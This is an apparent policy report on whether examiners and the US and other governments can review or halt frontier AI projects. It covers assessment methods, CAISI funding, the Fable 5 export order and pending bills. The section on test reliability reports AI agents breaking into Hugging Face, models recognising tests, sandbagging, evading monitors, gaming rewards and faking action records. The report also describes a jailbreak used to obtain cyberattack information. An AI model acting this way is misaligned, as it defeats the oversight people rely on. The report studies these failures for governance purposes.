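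The second was an investigation at OpenAI, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site and needed six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of API credits. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

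### One review or a permanent presence?

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment over a single review before launch. A single review is easier for a company to accept, both sides know what it will cost, and it has a natural end, when the examiners must report what they found. Their best argument for continuous assessment is that some evidence may disappear before a model is finished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that signs of scheming (pretending to follow instructions while pursuing another goal) can increase during training and then vanish, because the model no longer writes such thoughts down or has learned to phrase them innocently. An examiner who sees only the finished model would miss those signs.

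Continuous access also lets assessors notice changes sooner. If they already know the systems and have legal agreements in place, they can start work the same day. They can also check whether a repair still works after the company changes something else. For companies that aren't ready for continuous access, the paper suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after events such as a large jump in capability, wider permissions for agents or a failed safety control. But companies would usually have to report these events themselves, since outsiders seldom see them.

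Other industries already use resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant. Bank supervisors have a permanent presence at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. But these inspectors check against fairly settled standards, and nobody has yet written comparable standards for a company that automates its own research.

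Assessors stationed permanently at a company can lose their independence if they grow friendly with the staff they watch or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, requiring a waiting period before they join a developer, and having colleagues outside the company check their findings. But rotation loses the familiarity that makes a resident assessor useful, and few people are qualified to take over.

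Continuous assessment also has no built-in verdict, which is a larger weakness for a pre-launch review. The proposed assessors would report to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved problems to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If capability doubled every 30 days, a project would become eight times as capable between quarterly reports. To work as a pre-launch review, the arrangement would need conditions that everyone had agreed in advance, such as a limit on how capable a model may become before the company stops and waits for a decision, and somebody with the power to enforce them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded assessors, but that promise does not commit their companies to stop.

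### Can examiners trust the tests?

Even with good access, examiners depend on tests, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. These figures leave out any cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

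More recent models give further reasons for doubt. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could deliberately do badly on tests when told to, and could evade even monitors designed to catch this. It is also better than its predecessor at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and at controlling what it writes. Both abilities could weaken monitors, which rely on written reasoning. In METR's experiments, monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could read the reasoning and 52% when they could not. Training can also make the reasoning less trustworthy. Anthropic found that a technical error had caused 8% of the episodes in one kind of training to partly reward a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.

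A related problem is cheating during training, when a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Anthropic's monitors reliably caught about 90% of the known cheats they were tested on. When Anthropic let a model see the monitor's reasoning and revise the cheats that had been caught, about 40% of them fell below the level that counted as serious. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard. The company's automated alignment tests also found no severe problem in a model with a strong tendency to seek rewards, yet that model readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

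The records may be unreliable too. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts OpenAI gave them. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs of techniques for faking the record of an agent's actions.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.4%. If dangerous models often recognise the test, so that it flags only 30% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%, though a failure still raises it to 25%. Tests that models can recognise are therefore a poor basis for approving a project, but they can still justify a closer look or a delay.

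### What can AI regulators learn from drug approval?

People who propose a mandatory review often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which examines this comparison, defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before its next step, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Companies test to the regulator's standard because they need its approval, and a company with more drugs in development has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

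Drug regulation depends on several conditions. A drug is a particular molecule, so everyone knows what the regulator has approved. The regulator knows who the companies are, and they register their trials. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale. Researchers are also familiar with the likely harms. For example, they have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, they know how to detect the damage, and they can estimate how often it happens from trials with many patients.

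Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Developers can alter a model with further training or connect it to new tools, and there is no settled rule for when it becomes a new product that needs a new approval. A drug kept off the market after failing its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves can steal an unreleased model, and others may develop something similar. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, or before a company operates a large data centre. The case for such early approval is even stronger in a fast takeoff.

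They consider the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. A regulator can't estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, US regulators' stress tests for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. There is also no large trial to learn from, because a fast takeoff might happen only once. In a drug trial, thousands of patients can take the drug, and some can have a bad reaction without ending the experiment.

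Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do what they promised. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. If AI developers neglected their obligations after an approval at a similar rate, the regulator might not have five years to find out.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, noting that the FDA's system took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration, reporting and incident records, and use what they learn to design better tests. Countries could also learn from each other. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell report that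 it moved towards the stricter American standard, although one might have expected the opposite.

The FDA uses surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as the growth of a tumour, that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as death. A measure of how much AI has sped up research might serve the same purpose for a takeoff. It would at least show examiners that they have less time. But doctors can follow patients to check whether tumour growth predicts death, whereas nobody can yet check which speed-up predicts a loss of control.

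Learning by experience is a reasonable way to regulate most products, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it is flawed for AI because the worst outcomes could leave conditions "from which it is hard to escape". Regulators would have some room for trial and error under the slower forecasts, but under the faster ones they would need to have done most of their learning on earlier, weaker models.

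In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. He still wants mandatory vetting, with decisions that expire after a set time and are reversible where possible. That would suit a field in which findings quickly go out of date. But the decision he proposes would come before public release, usually after the developer has begun using the model internally.

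### Who would do the examining?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, could take on some of this work. It tests models for dangerous abilities, but developers take part voluntarily. In May 2026, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI had a budget of about $15 million a year and needed $26 million to do a basic version of the job the government had given it, or $84 million to do the full version. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers.

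| Budget for CAISI or an enlarged version | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Present budget | about $15 million |
| Basic version, according to the Institute for Progress | $26 million |
| White House request for the 2027 financial year | $27 million |
| Full version, according to the Institute for Progress | $84 million |
| Enlarged centre, according to the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
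| Third Way's recommendation | at least $100 million |
| Same share of government spending as in Britain | $850 million |

Weinbaum and Tellis put the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. CAISI's present budget would therefore pay for roughly 43 such people and nothing else. Alternatively, it would cover the AI credits for about 37 analyses on the scale of the OpenAI investigation, but leave no money for staff to run them. Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Examining AI would take far fewer people because there are far fewer frontier developers than banks, but the gap still shows how little the government has invested so far.

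There is unusually broad agreement that this is too little. The right-leaning America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* objects that CAISI lacks proper funding and a basis in statute, so an administration could close or redirect it without asking Congress. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that Congress let CAISI advise senior officials and AI companies directly, so that its warnings don't have to go through the Department of Commerce first.

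Even with more money, outside examiners could lack access to models and enough staff. Weinbaum and Tellis note that the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release. Staff are scarce because governments have to compete with the salaries offered by the companies under examination. Nonprofits have the same difficulty, and Charnock and colleagues expect that they would have to take staff away from other testing to place people inside several companies.

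If AI agents can read transcripts and run tests, a small team of examiners could get through far more material, and its work might speed up along with the research it is examining. But the team would have to trust models that may share the faults it is looking for and may well come from the company under review. The agents in the OpenAI investigation were often unreliable, which suggests that examiners still need people to check the results.

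### What can a flawed examination catch?

For these reasons, examiners probably could not certify a fast-takeoff project as safe. The trial at Anthropic is good evidence that they could still find projects that are plainly unsafe. In three weeks, one person with access to only part of one system found several weaknesses at a company that takes safety more seriously than most. Finding them did not require a theory of how minds work or a forecast of the takeoff. OpenAI's failure before the Hugging Face attack was similarly basic, since the monitors that read its agents' reasoning were not running on the tests involved. An assessor who checked where the monitors were running could have found that gap beforehand.

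Companies can also change their behaviour before an examination begins. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies test more under approval regulation because the regulator sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. An AI company that expected assessors to look for unmonitored agents would probably look for them itself before the assessors arrived.

This defence is strongest against carelessness and much weaker against a well-run project whose model hides its aims, the case that worried Yudkowsky in 2003. Passing such a model could even do harm, if managers and officials relaxed because outsiders had approved it. Examiners can reduce this danger by reporting what they could not test, and by saying "we found no serious fault in these systems" instead of "this project is safe".

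An approval could also lapse after a certain amount of growth instead of on a fixed date. For example, a company might have to return for another review once its best internal model had improved by 25% on an agreed measure. That would mean a review about every 39 days at today's pace, or about every 10 days if the doubling time fell to 30 days. Reviews would automatically become more frequent as a takeoff began, but only if assessors could see the measurements as they came in and somebody could make the company stop when the approval ran out.

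## Can the United States government stop a launch?

Within ten days in June 2026, the US government tried two ways of controlling AI launches. First it set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Then it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Officials were concerned about cyberattacks in both cases, so neither measure was designed for AI that improves itself. But they are the best available evidence of what the government can do to a developer that wants to go ahead with a launch.

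### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together.

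An earlier draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May, would have allowed up to 90 days. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* attributes the delay in signing to disagreement inside the administration about how to balance oversight with innovation. The final order cut the period to 30 days. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

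The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

The order has two more weaknesses in a fast takeoff. First, the tests measure skill at cyberattacks, so a model could be excellent at AI research and still not qualify. Second, the 30 days are counted back from a release, and the company in the earlier example used models A and B only for its own research, so it would have had no release date to count from. Developers may ask about models still under development, so a cautious company could come forward sooner, but it would not have to.

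### Why critics call it licensing

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline and then kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House did preview it to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it.

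The White House had not made its framework for testing AI models public by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments.

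The "de facto" part of the criticism rests on what happened to OpenAI. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration asked the company to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved, and the restriction lasted about two weeks. Two weeks before that release, Anthropic had refused a request from the same administration and lost two products. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers comply because they expect to be worse off if they resist.

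De Mooy thinks it reasonable in principle for a government to review such models before release, but she objects to the procedure. After GPT-5.6, outsiders still could not tell when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when the time runs out. About 100 organisations had early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. She notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment, and sees no reason AI rules could not do the same.

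### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a less powerful model from the same family as Mythos 5, to customers worldwide. Its safeguards blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then used Fable 5 to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

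Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported. The licence requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick explained how to apply.

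Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. The only safe way to obey was to cut off everyone, and it did so that night. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the order, as Anthropic described it, also covered the company's own foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people best able to fix the problem.

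People in and around the government gave different reasons for it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make Fable 5 work as a "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. A fix should have been enough on Sacks's account, but the official's reason might have kept even a fixed model locked down.

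Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

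In February the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This history made the stated reason for the order harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the jailbreak was harmless.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)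 notes that Lutnick did not elaborate on that phrase.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked more cybersecurity questions and passed them to an older, weaker model. Some users then complained that the new version also refused basic biology questions and ordinary coding work. Lau and her co-authors report that Commerce reserved the right to look at the matter again.

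Accounts differ on whether the public can read the original letter, mainly because they were written at different times. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an early analysis, describes an order that the government had not disclosed. Bloomberg then obtained a copy and published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which discusses the letter's wording and legal citations. Two days later, members of Congress still relied on "publicly available accounts" when they questioned the department in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

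### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its implementing regulations, which cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It has done this fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security, the tool was familiar but nobody had used it so broadly.

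The government's case is clearest for a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so giving the weights to a foreigner looks very much like exporting technology. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send questions to its computers and get answers back. A control on weights alone would therefore affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary users.

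The government needs a different argument to cover those users. Rozenshtein discusses the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack tool. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such answers or items.

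Another argument relies on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. If foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities this way, as Anthropic has accused some of doing, access may amount to a transfer. The essay responds by comparing distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule, so being able to extract technology laboriously has not counted as receiving it.

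There are further problems for the government:

- In 2016 Commerce explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.
- One regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence uses and users from particular countries, including China and Russia. His letter applied to all foreigners and did not identify any military-intelligence use.
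- The regulations exempt widely distributed software, which might include a model on sale around the world.

Lutnick also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. That seems a better fit for a new AI model, but it still applies only to exports. A Biden-era rule had put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. That rule would have been the government's most natural legal tool when it wanted one a year later.

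Before the letter's text came out, Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible". The Harvard essay, written with the letter's citations available, calls it "novel and uncertain", and its arguments about ordinary users seem stronger. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide.

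The weakness of the law made little difference in the short run. Anthropic faced criminal penalties, so it obeyed first and negotiated afterwards. A government might be able to halt a dangerous project for two or three weeks with an order of doubtful legality. It could not count on the company obeying for long, especially if the company thought it was weeks from an enormous lead and was willing to go to court.

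### Would the same order stop a fast-takeoff project?

An enforcer has to find a project, get access to it, reach a sound verdict in time and stop it. Commerce did not have to find Fable 5, because Anthropic had announced it three days earlier. No one needed special access either, because the model was on sale and Amazon's researchers could test it as ordinary customers.

The verdict was the weakest part because there was no published standard, the two sides disagreed about what the tester had found, and accounts differed on what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. That may be a tolerable basis for a 19-day restriction on a product, but examiners who wanted to halt a company's whole research programme would need a much better one.

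Stopping the models took a few hours, which suggests that the government can get a known developer to withdraw a released model quickly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, and a well-known American company with employees, offices and customers has a lot to lose by refusing.

The Fable 5 case is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a model nobody outside the company has seen. Amazon could not have found a jailbreak in a model it had no access to, and Commerce would not have known which model to name. Outsiders could tell that Fable 5 had gone offline because their requests stopped working. If the government ordered a company to stop using an internal model, only people inside the company could confirm that it had.

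The order did affect internal use by foreign employees. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, so barring them from a model could slow a project considerably. But the order left American staff free to use both models for research, and it did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor. Americans who train a model in an American data centre are not exporting anything under any of the theories above. Barring foreign researchers also has less effect as a takeoff proceeds. If copies of a model, which have no nationality, do most of the research, the company needs its foreign researchers less.

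### Other federal powers

A month before the Anthropic order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered three laws that might let a president require reviews of frontier models and found none convincing. Their list did not include export controls, so it is a poor guide to what an administration might try, but it is still useful on what a court might accept.

The most promising law was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to let the government get industry to produce what the military needed in an emergency. One part lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work, and another provides loans and grants for critical materials. A third lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties".

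President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this law to require tests of AI models, but Trump withdrew the order in 2025. Ball and Frazier argue that the law's information powers exist to find weak points in military supply chains and are poorly suited to compelling disclosure of a model. Even if a court disagreed, the power to inspect a project would not by itself let the government stop it.

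The second candidate was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Harvard essay notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the law seems suited to restricting remote access. But it exempts "informational materials", and an AI model and its answers might qualify. Because it covers foreign dealings, it also has the same limitation as export control when the project is entirely domestic. Ball and Frazier dismiss it quickly, along with the third candidate, the Communications Act of 1934.

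The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has opened an inquiry into the large AI developers, enforces rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents and take action against a company that makes false promises about safety. These powers could help outsiders learn what a developer does internally. But they are a slow way to stop a launch, and the FTC would have little to enforce against a company that had promised nothing about its internal research.

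### Which bills would let an examiner block a launch?

Congress could give the government the power to stop a launch, which it now lacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for how Congress might do so. The two companies disagree about whether the government should have the final decision.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June blueprint, which would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, resembles US aircraft certification and would let the government block a deployment that failed its tests, or reverse one that had already happened.

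The deadline in OpenAI's plan matters because CAISI is small. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each finished models as often as Anthropic did between July and October, they would produce about 15 in four months. With 30 days for each review, CAISI would have nearly four under way at any time. Whenever it fell behind, developers would release models before their evaluations were finished, and in a takeoff it would fall behind just as the models became more dangerous.

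De Mooy also wants release to be the default once the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. She worries that an agency could otherwise block a product indefinitely by doing nothing. This protection is sensible for most models, but if a system might improve itself beyond anyone's control, an objection after release could come too late, so the default should probably be to wait. One compromise would be to allow most models to be released at the deadline and require explicit approval only for those above a high, published threshold.

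The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to what a fast takeoff requires. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover all three kinds of launch.

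According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. The attorney general could ask a federal court in Washington to enforce an order, and the court would have to act quickly. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. At that rate, one violation lasting 90 days would cost $900 million. A company that expected to outrun every competitor might decide to pay that, but its executives would be less willing to risk prison.

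The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand H100 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many, running nonstop at full speed. The rule would therefore apply only to large companies. Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would have weakened Hibbard's, and De Mooy warns that extra training that takes little compute can also add dangerous abilities. Counting fine-tuning toward the total partly addresses these problems, but the rule would still miss a model that becomes dangerous while staying below the limit.

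The FRONTIER Act would still let a company start using a new model internally without prior review or permission, and the secretary would need evidence of imminent catastrophe to intervene. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, notes that companies would have to report a loss of control over a model even if it did no harm, so the government might learn a lot but could "still only act on large events". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That change would matter a great deal in a takeoff, because by the time anyone could show that catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to stop the system.

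Several other proposals are simpler. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action. An older bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal would make companies submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

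Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes two proposals that go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists and would ban the release of superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards are in place.

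Both would depend on difficult definitions. The Sanders–Casar bill lists several criteria for superintelligence, and Claude probably already meets one of them, the ability to accelerate AI research. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until there is. A ban would have the same problem.

| Measure or proposal | What it applies to | Could the government stop the developer? |
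|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Release to trusted partners | No, the review is voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Release | No, and the developer may proceed after the deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | Deployment | Yes, and it could reverse a deployment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sale | Yes, if the developer had not submitted the model for testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, internal use and deployment | Yes, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
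| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development and release | Yes, through a pause and a ban |

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January 2027 they will control the committees and be able to summon executives to testify. In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

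New law is less certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes gridlock as a real possibility and bipartisan bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as more likely to pass.

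The FRONTIER Act may be losing some of that support. Lau and her colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would deal with a fast takeoff better but might be harder to pass.

In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a separate safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune in September, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The administration still prefers voluntary measures. On 3 December it agreed with six companies on dates for carrying out the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration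 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to submit a model for review before training it, using it internally or releasing it.

### Political misuse and free speech

An official who can stop a dangerous project can also punish a company for its politics, or spare a friendly one. The treatment of Anthropic is the obvious example of the first danger. Even if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, the government acted in secret against a company it was already fighting, and apparently left comparable models alone. Sparing a friendly company gets less attention but may be worse in a takeoff, because that company could be the one running the dangerous project.

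The existing arrangements offer little protection against either. Executive Order 14409 has a standard clause under which it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to demand reasons or an appeal. CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, and critics fear that officials could change or suppress CAISI's findings.

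People who favour a blocking power usually answer that the law should limit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a power the same month his company received the letter, but he also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". De Mooy's version would give developers a written explanation, a defined way to have any restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. The FRONTIER Act requires a written finding, sets time limits and involves a court.

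This is a fairly good answer, since the lack of a specific law did not protect Anthropic in June, when Lutnick stretched an old one. A statute with published standards would at least let a judge review the secretary's decision against them. But it would also extend his authority to training and internal use, where the evidence would often be secret and outsiders could not easily tell a real emergency from a pretext. A quick hearing before a judge with access to the classified evidence would help. In a fast takeoff, the hearing would probably have to come after the provisional order, so a company might lose several weeks to a bad decision even if the system worked properly.

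The free-speech objection is that a model or what it writes is a form of expression, and that American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Legion LegalTech has already argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 is informational material. The Harvard essay traces the export exemptions for such material and for widely distributed software to the First Amendment's protection of access to information.

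A court might reasonably treat a working cyberattack tool differently from an essay, even when both are text. The objection is strongest when the government stops a developer from publishing a model, and it has some force when the government cuts off customers who want to read the model's answers. It is weakest for internal use, because a company that runs an unreleased model to build a better one is not publishing anything.

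## What can US states, the European Union, Britain and China enforce?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. The European Union (EU) and China had rules earlier, and Britain has an experienced testing institute with no legal powers. None of the six makes a developer wait for an outside verdict before using a new model for its own research. China has the firmest control over public release, and the EU has the largest fines.

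| Jurisdiction | Must an outsider examine a model before release? | Can anyone forbid the release? | Do the rules cover internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | Yes, through confidential summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, but the developer must register | No | Yes, through confidential summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
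| Illinois, from January 2027 | No, but yearly audits begin in 2028 | No | Yes, through summaries | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| European Union | Not by law, though a voluntary code asks for it | Yes, for the EU market | Partly, and nobody has tested the boundary | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Britain | No | No | No | None |
| China | Yes, for many public services | Yes, by withholding registration | No | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

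### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the federal FRONTIER Act. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing more than 50 people. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. A company could truthfully report that none did and still release the model the same day.

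The law's most useful rule for an outside examination is that a developer must follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to finish an independent test before release, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can revise the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

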